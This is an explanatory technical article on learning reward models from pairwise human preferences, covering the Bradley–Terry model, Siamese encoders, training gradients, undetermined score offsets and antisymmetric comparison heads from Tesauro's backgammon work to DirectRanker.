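# Learning a reward model from pairwise preferences with a Siamese network, and why the symmetry of the comparison matters

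## Reward models, preference pairs and twin networks

A reward model is a learned function that gives an item a number, which should be higher the more people prefer the item. The item can be a position in a board game, a stretch of a robot's movement (a trajectory) or a text answer to a question. Engineers build reward models mainly for reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a program tries actions and training strengthens behaviour that brings more reward. In a video game, the points can serve as the reward, but most things people want from a machine have no built-in score.

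In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write one. A robot trained on a rough approximation might score well and still leave the table dirty. A person could watch the robot and give the reward directly, but reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So Christiano and colleagues collected a modest number of human judgements, fitted a reward model to them, and used the model to supply the reward. With 900 judgements, given in under an hour, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips.

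Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models with human feedback, describes the reward model as a replacement for the part of the environment that returns rewards. The reward model is a proxy, and its quality is limited by the quality of the judgements used to train it.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

For each judgement in the backflip experiment, a person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. The alternative was to have people score every clip and train a network to predict the scores.

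Tesauro had made a similar case for backgammon in the late 1980s, in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*. He argued that experts in many fields do not think in absolute scores; a backgammon player looks over the legal moves and chooses one. A scored data set would also need scores for the many bad moves that experts don't consider, because a network that never trains on bad moves tends to score everything highly. Recording the expert's choice avoids both problems, because the chosen move counts as better than each move the expert passed over.

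One objection to using comparisons is that scores seem to contain the same information and more, since anyone who has scores for two items can work out which is higher. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this objection in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each task went to 100 people. A randomly chosen group gave numbers, and the rest saw the same questions in pairs and said which answer was larger. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes in both groups.

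| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
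| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The last two tasks have no true answer, so "error" there means disagreement between people. Comparing had the lower error in every row, though only just for taglines. The objection is based on the assumption that people compare two things by scoring each and checking which score is higher, but apparently they don't. Comparisons do give less detail, since each one yields a single bit, whereas a rating from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend trying both methods on a small set of questions with known answers, and using comparisons only where their noise is low enough to make up for the lost detail.

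Later experiments with experts have mostly found the same. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers assess legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. On some tasks the lawyers compared documents in pairs, and on others they scored them against a detailed checklist. The correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for the ranking from comparisons and 0.150 for the ranking from checklists, where 1 is a perfect match. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a checklist.

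Those correlations pool many judgements, and the gap is far smaller for single judgements. The better document won 66.9% of the comparisons and 54.2% of the checklist contests. The better documents also tended to be longer. When Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge new pairs with the lengths reversed, they estimated that length accounted for about two thirds of the margin by which comparisons had beaten chance. Favouring longer documents may be legitimate, since thorough legal work runs long, or it may mean that people compare quickly because they take shortcuts. If so, a reward model trained on their judgements would learn the same shortcuts.

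The time saving also depends on the task. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), where a rating took only about ten seconds, comparing was not significantly faster, but the raters agreed with one another more. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts both rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings. On a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, the rankings from comparisons reached 0.795 and those from ratings 0.697. Zhao and colleagues also point out that comparisons put the paintings in order but give no absolute scale, so the winner of a weak group and the winner of a strong group look alike.

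### From comparisons to scores

A preference pair consists of two items and a label that records which one a judge preferred, or that the judge preferred neither. An item's score, *r*, is the single number the network gives it before any comparison. The network must learn scores that account for the labels.

People who compare the same pair twice don't always choose the same item. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose between two answers from a language model, and ten of them judged their pairs again three days later. They made the same choice in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. A rule that the item with the higher score always wins gives each pair a fixed winner, so it could not fit both sessions. These results suggest predicting a probability instead,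 which moves further from one half as the gap in quality grows.

The usual tool for this is the sigmoid, a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

At *z* = 0 it equals one half. It approaches 1 for large positive *z* and 0 for large negative *z*. The Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952, applies the sigmoid to the difference between two scores:

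P(*a* beats *b*) = sigmoid(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))

If *a* scores one point more than *b*, *a* wins with a probability of 73%. Swapping the two makes the gap −1, which gives *b* the remaining 27%. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings likewise predicts how often one beats the other.

An equivalent way to write the model gives each item a strength e^*r* and makes its chance of winning its share of the two strengths combined:

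P(*a* beats *b*) = e^*r*(*a*) / (e^*r*(*a*) + e^*r*(*b*))

When the items are trajectories, a clip's score is the sum of the rewards at each of its steps. Christiano and colleagues used the formula this way, and *PrefMoE* (2026), which also learns rewards from preferences, starts from the same formula.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as scores of −2 and −3, so the data don't determine where zero lies, and the absolute scale is missing just as it was for the paintings. Christiano and colleagues had to choose a convention, so they shifted and rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training the robot on them.

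The formula also links separate comparisons. If *a* beats *b* 60% of the time and *b* beats *c* 60% of the time, then *a* must beat *c* about 69% of the time, because score gaps add up. This holds whether or not anyone has compared *a* with *c*. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) worked out this rule in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* and considered it an advantage of the model, since confidence builds along a chain of comparisons as one would expect. The rule is useful when the data cover only a small fraction of the possible pairs, but it assumes that people's preferences follow this pattern, and they may not.

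A third assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring the lower-scored option falls to almost nothing as the gap in scores grows. But a tired rater can press the wrong button on even the easiest pair. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps any predicted probability at 95%.

### Twin networks for similarity and for preference

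The same network computes both *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*). This network, called a shared encoder, uses a single set of weights to process each item of a pair separately. Its output, the encoding, may be a single number or a long list of numbers. A comparison head then turns the two encodings into a prediction about the pair. The encoder and head together are called a Siamese network, or twin network. In the plain Bradley–Terry case, each item's encoding is its score, and the head only subtracts one score from the other and applies the sigmoid.

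The name "Siamese network" comes from a system for detecting forged signatures. Bromley, Guyon and colleagues (1994), in *Signature Verification using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network*, fed the pen movements of two signatures through two identical sub-networks. They compared the two encodings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the encodings point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Training pushed the cosine towards 1 for two genuine signatures by the same person, and towards −1 (in some cases −0.9) when one was a forgery. The best network accepted 95.5% of genuine signatures at a setting that detected 80% of forgeries.

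Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun, in *Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification*, later took much the same approach to photographs of faces, using a distance between encodings instead of the cosine. They note that this measure is symmetric because the same function with the same parameters processes both pictures. Face verification requires this symmetry, since whether two photographs show the same person cannot depend on which comes first.

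Unlike similarity, preference depends on the order of the pair. If *a* is better than *b*, then *b* is worse than *a*, so a network should reverse its prediction when the inputs are swapped. This property, called antisymmetry, means that the swap flips the sign of the output, so that the two win probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the encoder gives *a* the number 2 and *b* the number 1. A similarity head takes the distance between them, which is 1 in either order, while a preference head takes the difference, which is 1 in one order and −1 in the other. The encoder is the same in both cases, and only the head differs. No amount of data could teach a distance head preferences, because it discards the one fact the label records, which item won. Burges and colleagues noted in a footnote that their ranking network could be viewed as Siamese-like, but that Siamese networks used cosine similarity.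 The term has since broadened to cover networks with either kind of head.

Sharing the encoder does not guarantee that the output is symmetric or antisymmetric, because the head can still treat the two encodings differently. For example, it might concatenate them and apply a layer with separate weights for the left and the right. The network might then give *a* a 73% chance of winning when *a* comes first, and *b* a 60% chance when *b* comes first. These chances add up to 133% instead of 100%, so no scores *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) could produce them. Anyone using the network to choose between *a* and *b* would pick whichever was listed first.

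### From backgammon to language models

Today's reward models descend fairly directly from earlier networks that learned from comparisons. In the late 1980s Tesauro trained a backgammon network on pairs of positions, building it from two matching halves so that swapping the positions inverted its output. In 2005 Burges and colleagues applied the same principle to web search in RankNet, which they tested on 17,004 queries from a commercial search engine. RankNet learned from pairs but scored one page at a time, because running the model on every pair of results would have been too slow for many applications. Christiano and colleagues brought comparisons to deep reinforcement learning in 2017, using the learned score as the reward for training an agent. The standard reward model for language models today, as Lambert describes it, is itself a language model with one small layer added at the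 end, which turns the model's internal representation of a question and its answer into a single score.

Instead of scoring each answer separately, some current systems give a language model both answers in one prompt and ask which is better. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt of this type, which includes an instruction not to let the order of the answers influence the decision. A Bradley–Terry model needs no such instruction, because it subtracts one score from the other, so the order doesn't affect which answer it prefers. Reading both items together can still improve results. *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robots, processes two videos in a single pass, so the network can relate moments in one directly to moments in the other. This raised a measure of how well the model ranks trajectories from 0.325, for a Bradley–Terry version, to 0.655. But joint reading does not by itself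 guarantee that swapping the videos will reverse the verdict.

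## Training the shared encoder on preference pairs

Training starts from a network with random weights or, for text, from an existing language model. Each step takes a preference pair, or more often a batch of pairs, and adjusts the weights so that the winner's score rises relative to the loser's. With *a* as the winner and *b* as the loser, a step goes as follows:

1. Run *a* through the encoder to get *r*(*a*), then run *b* through the same encoder, with the same weights, to get *r*(*b*).
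2. Subtract to get the gap, *r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*).
3. Apply the sigmoid to the gap. The result, *p*, is the probability that the model gives to the outcome the judge reported.
4. Compute the loss, −log *p*, using the natural logarithm.
5. Change every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The loss is close to 0 when *p* is close to 1, is 0.693 when *p* is 0.5, and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. Minimising the sum of −log *p* over all pairs selects the weights that make the recorded labels most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. Lambert points out that maximising the average of *p* itself would be a different objective. Some programs compute −log *p* in the equivalent form log(1 + e^(−gap)). A tie can count in the loss as half a win for each item.

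### The gradient

The last step needs the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each weight. The slope of the sigmoid is *p*(1 − *p*), and the slope of −log *p* is −1/*p*. Multiplying them shows that the loss changes with the gap at a rate of −(1 − *p*). The gap depends on the weights through both scores, so the chain rule gives:

gradient = −(1 − *p*)(∇*r*(*a*) − ∇*r*(*b*))

Here ∇*r*(*a*) is the direction of weight change that raises *a*'s score fastest. Training moves the weights against the loss gradient, which pushes them towards a higher score for *a* and a lower one for *b*.

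The factor 1 − *p* scales the gradient from each pair. It is 0.01 when the model already gives the labelled preference a probability of 99%, so such pairs soon add almost nothing to training. It is 0.5 when the model gives both options even odds, and 0.95 when the model gives the labelled preference a probability of only 5%. Mislabelled pairs therefore get a large weight too, though it never exceeds 1.

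This factor also makes the predictions match how often each item wins. Suppose ten people judge the same pair and seven prefer *a*. Their seven labels push the gap up with total strength 7(1 − *p*), and the other three push it down with strength 3*p*. These balance at *p* = 0.7. If all ten prefer *a*, no label pushes the gap down, so it can keep growing, though ever more slowly. Practitioners therefore limit training. Lambert gives a single pass through the data as the most common practice for language models. Christiano and colleagues penalised large weights, tuning the penalty so that the loss on held-out pairs stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

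The factor ∇*r*(*a*) − ∇*r*(*b*) determines which weights move. In the simplest encoder, each item is a list of two features and its score is a weighted sum, *r*(*x*) = *w*·*x*, so ∇*r*(*x*) is *x*. If the weights are *w* = (0.2, −0.1), the winner is *a* = (2, 1) and the loser is *b* = (1, 3), then *a* − *b* is (1, −2) and 1 − *p* is 0.401, so the gradient is (−0.401, 0.803). A step of size 0.5 subtracts half of this gradient from the weights.

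| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Weights *w* | (0.2, −0.1) | (0.401, −0.501) |
| Winner's score *r*(*a*) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Loser's score *r*(*b*) | −0.1 | −1.103 |
| Gap | 0.4 | 1.403 |
| Probability *p* | 0.599 | 0.803 |
| Loss | 0.513 | 0.220 |

The winner's score happens not to change, so the whole improvement comes from the drop in the loser's score. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it does not matter which one moves. A second step of the same size would widen the gap by only 0.49, compared with 1.00 for the first, because 1 − *p* has shrunk to 0.197.

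If both items also have a third feature with the value 5, the difference in that feature is zero, so its weight does not move. Whatever the two items have in common cancels, which is useful when the common part has nothing to do with the judge's choice. But the cancellation also makes the update smaller when the items are nearly identical. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Distance Distracts* that for the final scoring layer, the size of the gradient is exactly 1 − *p* times the distance between the two encodings. Among pairs on which a model was about equally wrong, those with more distant encodings still had larger gradients. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the reasoning pairs had both the closest encodings and the smallest gradients. In such a pair, one answer may be a correct program and the other the same program with a single fatal error.

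Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance between encodings and divides it by the pair's own distance. It improved results on the reasoning category by more than 5%. They justify the extra weight on close pairs by noting that, in well-curated data, these are often hard cases with a clear right answer. But in carelessly labelled data, the judge may have been unable to tell the two responses in a close pair apart, and NormBT would then give more weight to an arbitrary label.

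### Adapting the recipe to trajectories and text

Because a clip's score is the sum of its step rewards, the gradient contains the sum of ∇*r* over the winning clip minus the sum over the losing clip. One label therefore pushes up the reward of every step in the winning clip with the same factor, 1 − *p*, even steps that did not affect the person's choice. The network can learn which steps matter only by training on them in many different pairs.

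A plain sum also assumes that every moment counts equally. *Preference Transformer* (2023) replaces it with a weighted sum, in which the network computes both the weights and the step rewards, and each reward can depend on earlier steps. The main output of *Robometer* is instead an estimate of the robot's progress in each video frame, with comparisons of whole trajectories as an auxiliary training signal.

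In the design Lambert describes for text, a small linear layer at the end of the language model, called a scalar head, computes a score from the model's internal representation at the last token (a word or piece of a word). The program scores the prompt with the preferred answer, then with the rejected one, and the rest of the step is the same as before.

Text preference data often come as rankings instead of single pairs. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, people ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Many of these pairs share an answer, and shuffling them into the data as if they were independent made the reward model overfit. OpenAI instead put all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch and averaged their losses, so that a prompt with nine answers counts no more than a prompt with four.

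Some data also record how much better the winner was. Meta used this information for Llama 2 by subtracting a margin from the score gap before applying the sigmoid. If a judge rated the answers 5 and 2, the margin could be 3. A gap of 3 would normally give *p* = 0.95, and the pair would have almost no further effect on the scores. With the margin, the same gap gives *p* = 0.5, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements from it.

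### Recovering an expert's utility function

Huang, Filstroff and colleagues (2022) used a Siamese network to learn a person's opinion about a whole function in *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge*. Bayesian optimisation looks for the lowest point of a function that is expensive to evaluate, such as the outcome of a laboratory experiment. An expert may have a good idea of the function's shape without being able to state its values, so the researchers asked the expert which of two points was higher. They treated the expert's beliefs as a hidden utility function that the encoder should recover.

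A simpler alternative is a network that joins the two inputs into one vector and predicts directly which is preferred. It could learn to predict the comparisons, but it wouldn't score items individually, so it couldn't be used to learn about the utility function. The Siamese network uses the plain Bradley–Terry form, so it gives every item a score.

To save the expert's time, Huang and colleagues kept a probability distribution over the network's weights and asked about the pairs for which plausible weights gave the most conflicting predictions. They compared the network with an established method based on Gaussian processes, a statistical model of unknown functions. They took the labels from three data sets with known numerical targets and tested both methods on predicting 1,000 unseen comparisons.

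| Data set | Comparisons used | Gaussian process | Siamese network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine CPU | 50 | 67.3% | 81.1% |
| Machine CPU | 100 | 69.5% | 84.4% |
| Boston Housing | 50 | 67.4% | 83.4% |
| Boston Housing | 100 | 69.3% | 85.9% |
| Pyrimidine | 50 | 71.0% | 79.6% |
| Pyrimidine | 100 | 79.3% | 86.6% |

The network learned the shape of the function but not its scale. The labels contained no noise, so any scores in the right order would fit them equally well. Noisy labels carry more information, because under the Bradley–Terry model the win rate depends on the size of the gap between the two items' scores.

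Because the scale was missing, Huang and colleagues could not use the trained network directly as a model of the real function. They kept its inner layers and trained a new output layer on actual measurements. In one test, eight students studied plots of three functions for two minutes each and then answered 25 comparison questions per function. They were right between 70% and 77% of the time on average, and their answers sped up the search. A simulated expert who was right only half the time made the search slower than having no expert.

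### From pairs to essay grades

Hallaç and Oğul (2026) tried the same idea in *Pair2Score*, keeping the encoder and replacing the head of a language model that grades essays. The encoder is LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small open model. They trained it using small added matrices called LoRA adapters, which kept the number of trained weights below 1% of the model's total. The encoder averages its representations of all the tokens in an essay, and a linear head without a bias term (a constant added to the output) turns the average into a score. The comparison is again the difference between two scores.

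Hallaç and Oğul used 3,911 essays by learners of English, with separate grades from 1 to 5 for grammar, vocabulary and syntax. They made pairs from these grades, aiming for a difference of at least one point within each pair, and trained on about 3,000 or 6,000 pairs at a time. After this first stage, they discarded the head and trained a new one to predict the grades. In half of the variants, the new head also received the encoding from the first stage as an extra input. They trained the baseline on grades from the start, without pairs. They evaluated the models with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the human grades and 0 for chance agreement, and penalises large errors most.

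| | Grammar | Vocabulary | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades only | 0.679 | 0.614 | 0.647 |
| Best of eight variants with pairs | 0.682 | 0.620 | 0.650 |

The best variant beat the baseline on all three traits and in 11 of the 15 individual runs (three traits, five data splits each), with an average gain of 0.012 over all 15. But this comparison favours the pairs, because the best of eight variants will often beat a single baseline by luck. Only four of the 24 averages (eight variants on three traits) were above the baseline. The evidence that training on pairs improves grading is therefore weak. The pairs also added no new information, because they came from the same grades that the second stage used, so the experiment did not test what separately collected comparisons would add.

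Training for one pass through the pairs generally led to better grading than training for up to ten passes, especially with the smaller set of pairs. Across 120 runs, accuracy at ranking pairs was almost uncorrelated with the quality of the final grades (a correlation of 0.05).

### What pairs cannot determine

A second stage was necessary because comparisons leave a constant in the scores undetermined, so they cannot produce a grade alone. For the same reason, Hallaç and Oğul lost nothing by omitting the bias term, which would have added the same amount to both scores and always had a gradient of zero.

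Reward models for text usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so a different constant can be added to the scores for each prompt without changing the predicted preferences. Suppose a model scores two answers to a tax law question at 2 and 1, and two answers to a cooking question at 7 and 6. Subtracting 10 from both cooking scores moves them below the tax scores but changes no prediction about any training pair. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) represents these constants as a term *C*(*x*) added to the reward, where *x* is the prompt, and any choice of *C* fits the data equally well.

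The same problem arises whenever the data fall into groups that no comparison links. In a graph where each item is a node and each comparison is an edge between two nodes, every disconnected piece has its own undetermined constant. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) measures how well the graph is connected by using the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the share of comparisons that each pair of items received. This eigenvalue is zero when the graph is in pieces, and small when only a few comparisons connect them. The paper's bound on the error of the learned scores divides by a lower limit on this eigenvalue, so weak links between groups weaken the guarantee.

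A prompt's constant doesn't affect which of its answers scores highest. It matters when someone combines several reward models by taking the lowest of their scores, because each model may have settled on a different constant. *Helping or Herding?* penalizes the square of *r*(*a*) + *r*(*b*), which pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero. The scores of the cooking answers would move towards 0.5 and −0.5, and so would those of the tax answers. *PerSPL* (2026) tests a similar penalty and finds signs that it acts on scores across prompts rather than directly on comparisons within a prompt. Luo and colleagues require the scores of all possible answers to a prompt to sum to zero.

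A single constant added to every score is easier to set. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) shifts the InstructGPT reward model's scores so that answers written by the human labellers average zero before the model is used for reinforcement learning. With trajectories, the choice of constant can affect what the agent learns. A constant added to the reward of every step cancels in the comparison when two clips have the same length, but if the agent's episodes vary in length, a positive constant gives it more reward for lasting longer and a negative one gives it more for finishing sooner.

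Normalising selects one of the many sets of scores that fit, but it cannot show whether the cooking answers are better than the tax answers. In practice, the level that a trained network gives each prompt may still be informative. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six reward models, each selecting the best 30% of a pool of answers to many prompts. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, the selected answers averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting each prompt's level, estimated from a separate set of answers, left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but lowered the average helpfulness of the selection for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Three of the six had learned only from pairs, and two of those had the largest drops. The levels may be informative because the encoder is shared across prompts, so features that marked good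 answers to one prompt also raise scores on others.

Other kinds of labels can supply the missing level. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models to match each prompt's average rating as well as the differences between its answers. At the larger of two model sizes, this model selected answers that were 0.118 points more helpful than those selected by a model trained on the differences alone. The differences-only model was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%), so a test of that ability would have favoured the model that selected less helpful answers. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds labels that record whether a single answer's quality exceeds a fixed threshold. Two such thresholds are enough to determine both the level and the spread of opinion about each answer.

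People can also compare answers to different prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, see no theoretical reason to stay within one prompt. They prove that, under certain assumptions, answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average, so judges label more of the comparisons correctly. In one of their examples, a tenfold increase in the variance of quality raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 84.3%. The proof assumes that a given difference in quality is as easy to see across prompts as within one, which is doubtful when one answer explains a tax rule and the other a recipe.

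### What theory guarantees for deep networks

The classical Bradley–Terry model estimates a separate score for each item, so the number of comparisons it needs for *N* items grows at least in proportion to *N* log *N*. A public ranking of chatbots that Sun and colleagues cite had 1.7 million comparisons for only 130 models. Reward models for text often have just *N*/2 comparisons for *N* answers, with each answer appearing once, which is too few to estimate separate scores. A shared encoder instead estimates one function of the items' features, so a comparison between two answers also affects the scores of similar answers. Sun and colleagues prove that, as the number of comparisons grows, a suitable network's scores approach the true reward up to an additive constant.

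Their result assumes that the true reward is a smooth function of the features and that training comes close to the lowest possible loss. The bound on the error in a score gap also gets worse as one item becomes much more likely to be preferred, because a large change in the gap then barely changes the probability. This favours comparing items of similar quality, whereas their argument for comparing across prompts favours large differences, which are easier to label.

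Luo and colleagues give a guarantee for a finite number of comparisons. They bound the regret, which is the true reward lost by choosing the item that the learned model scores highest instead of the best one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound shrinks with the number of comparisons *N* as:

*N*^(−*β* / ((*d* + 2*β*)(3 − 2*α*)))

Here *d* is the number of input features, *β* measures how smooth the true reward is, and *α*, between 0 and 1, measures how clear people's preferences are. Specifically, the share of prompts on which the best answer's chance of winning is within *t* of one half must shrink at least as fast as *t*^(*α*/(1 − *α*)). When *α* = 0, this condition places no restriction on preferences, and *α* = 1 is the limit of noiseless preferences.

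With *d* = 10 and *β* = 2, halving the bound takes about two million times as many comparisons when *α* is 0, but this factor falls to 128 as *α* approaches 1. These figures describe a worst case, and real networks may learn much faster. Language models represent text with thousands of features, which makes the bound too loose to estimate how much data a real project needs. It does predict that clear preferences help a great deal, and Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated data. In 10% to 80% of the training pairs, they replaced the probability that one item would beat the other with a random value between 40% and 60%. Regret on clean test data rose as they altered more pairs.

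## Building a comparison that reverses when the inputs are swapped

Let *f*(*a*, *b*) be the output of the comparison head before any sigmoid, with positive values favouring *a* and negative values favouring *b*. The comparison is antisymmetric if every pair of items satisfies

*f*(*a*, *b*) = −*f*(*b*, *a*)

Putting the same item in both places gives *f*(*a*, *a*) = −*f*(*a*, *a*). Only zero equals its own negative, so *f*(*a*, *a*) = 0 and an item always ties with itself. The two win probabilities add up to 1 because sigmoid(−*z*) = 1 − sigmoid(*z*):

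P(*a* beats *b*) + P(*b* beats *a*) = sigmoid(*f*(*a*, *b*)) + sigmoid(−*f*(*a*, *b*)) = 1

Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell (2025) reason in the other direction in *Model inference for ranking from pairwise comparisons*. They start from the fact that one of two players must win, so the players' chances add up to 1, and derive the antisymmetry of *f* from that.

*RewardUQ* (2026) explains how preference comparison differs from ordinary classification. A spam filter can be more accurate on spam than on legitimate mail because the two classes contain different messages. With preference pairs, swapping the items changes the label from "the first item wins" to "the second item wins", so both classes contain the same pairs. An antisymmetric model gets a pair right in both orders or wrong in both. If a model's design doesn't guarantee antisymmetry, running the test pairs in both orders is a simple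 way to check for it.

### Tesauro's two conditions

Tesauro set two conditions for his backgammon network that an ordinary network does not guarantee. First, it had to rate the same position as better regardless of which one was on the left, so swapping the positions had to invert the output exactly. Second, its comparisons had to be transitive, because a network that ranks *a* above *b*, *b* above *c* and *c* above *a* cannot determine which move to play.

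His solution was to split the network into two halves, each of which receives only one of the positions. The weights W1 lead from position *a* to its hidden units (the units between input and output), and W2 does the same for *b*. W3 and W4 lead from the two groups of hidden units to a single output unit. Tesauro required that

W1 = W2 and W3 = −W4

The constraint W1 = W2 makes the two halves of the network a shared encoder. If *h*(*a*) is the hidden units' response to position *a*, the constraint W3 = −W4 gives the output unit the input W3·*h*(*a*) − W3·*h*(*b*), which changes sign when the positions are swapped. The comparison is also transitive because no connection crosses between the halves. Each half therefore reduces its position to a single number, W3·*h*(*a*) or W3·*h*(*b*), and numbers always have a consistent order.

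That number is a score, though the network never trained on scores. Tesauro considered this an important benefit because some backgammon decisions, such as whether to double the stakes, depend on how good a position is in itself, and not only on which of two moves is better.

Tesauro compared the new network with an earlier one he had trained to score individual moves. Both learned from 400 games in which he had played both sides, and he set aside 200 test positions in each of five categories. The table shows how often each network chose the move he had chosen. "Bearing off" means removing pieces from the board at the end of the game, and "bearing in" means bringing them into the home board beforehand.

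| Category | Scoring network | Comparison network |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing off | 82% | 83% |
| Bearing in | 54% | 60% |
| Opponent bearing off | 56% | 54% |
| Opponent bearing in | 60% | 66% |
| All other positions | 58% | 65% |

The last category was the largest and hardest, and mattered most for the quality of play. The comparison network achieved its 65% with about 300 weights, compared with about 8,000 for the scoring network. The comparison network had no hidden units, because adding them did not help, so its score for a position was a weighted sum of 289 inputs.

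With 200 test positions, each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points, so the gain in any one category could be partly luck. The new network also won more complete games. Its share of wins rose from 59% to 64% against Gammontool, a commercial program, and from about 35% to 42% against Tesauro himself. It also made fewer serious blunders.

These gains can't be credited to symmetry alone, because Tesauro also changed the training data and the input. The new network learned from about 40 comparisons per position, where the old one had learned from three or four scored moves. Its input was a plain description of the board after each move, whereas the old network's input described the move itself in terms borrowed from expert players. Tesauro reports no results for a comparison network without the weight constraints, so their effect can't be isolated.

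### The DirectRanker theorem

Köppel, Segner and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Learning to Rank by Neural Networks Revisited*, worked out which parts of such a network are responsible for its consistency. Their network, DirectRanker, sorts web pages by relevance to a search query. A shared encoder *e* of any design turns each page into a list of numbers. The network subtracts one list from the other and passes the result to a single output neuron:

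*f*(*a*, *b*) = *τ*(*w*·(*e*(*a*) − *e*(*b*)))

Here *w* holds the output neuron's weights and *τ* is its activation function. The neuron has no bias. The function *τ* must be odd, meaning that *τ*(−*z*) = −*τ*(*z*), and must preserve signs, so that *τ*(*z*) is positive when *z* is positive and negative when *z* is negative. The theorem states that any such network is antisymmetric and transitive, whatever its weights. The proof is short:

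1. Define *r*(*a*) = *w*·*e*(*a*). The input to *τ* is then *r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*).
2. Swapping the items reverses the sign of this difference. Because *τ* is odd, the output reverses its sign too, so *f*(*b*, *a*) = −*f*(*a*, *b*).
3. Suppose *f*(*a*, *b*) ≥ 0 and *f*(*b*, *c*) ≥ 0. Because *τ* preserves signs, *r*(*a*) ≥ *r*(*b*) and *r*(*b*) ≥ *r*(*c*). Hence *r*(*a*) ≥ *r*(*c*), and *f*(*a*, *c*) ≥ 0.

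The output neuron reduces the encoder's output, which may be hundreds of numbers, to one score per item. RankNet, which Burges and colleagues built for search, is the special case *τ*(*z*) = tanh(*z*/2), trained with the usual log loss by gradient descent. Since tanh(*z*/2) equals 2·sigmoid(*z*) − 1, this output is the Bradley–Terry win probability rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

An odd head that does not preserve signs can contradict the scores. Sine is one such function. If *a* scores 2 points more than *b*, and *b* scores 2 more than *c*, a sine head gives sin(2) = 0.91 for each of these pairs but sin(4) = −0.76 for *a* against *c*, so *c* beats *a* despite scoring 4 points lower. A head that is not odd loses antisymmetry, though designers sometimes choose one for pairs that may have no winner.

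The single-neuron head also matters, because several layers of odd functions without biases would still reverse on a swap but could produce cycles. Suppose the encodings are *a* = (1, 1, −2), *b* = (−1, 2, −1) and *c* = (0, 0, 0), and the head applies tanh to each of the three differences and adds the results. For *a* against *b*, the differences are 2, −1 and −1, and the output is 0.96 − 0.76 − 0.76 = −0.56. The pairs *b* against *c* and *c* against *a* have the same differences in another order, so their outputs are also −0.56. Thus *b* beats *a*, *c* beats *b*, and *a* beats *c*.

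Köppel and colleagues use "antisymmetry" in two senses. For the network's output, it has the meaning given above. For the relation "at least as relevant as", it means that if *x* is not at least as relevant as *y*, then *y* is at least as relevant as *x*. Others call this completeness, because any two items can be ranked against each other. In the usual mathematical definition, two different items cannot tie in an antisymmetric order. DirectRanker does not satisfy this, since two different pages can have equal scores. *Ranking Creative Language Characteristics in Small Data Scenarios* (2020), which applies DirectRanker to creative language, avoids the confusion by calling the result a "total quasiorder", where "total" means complete.

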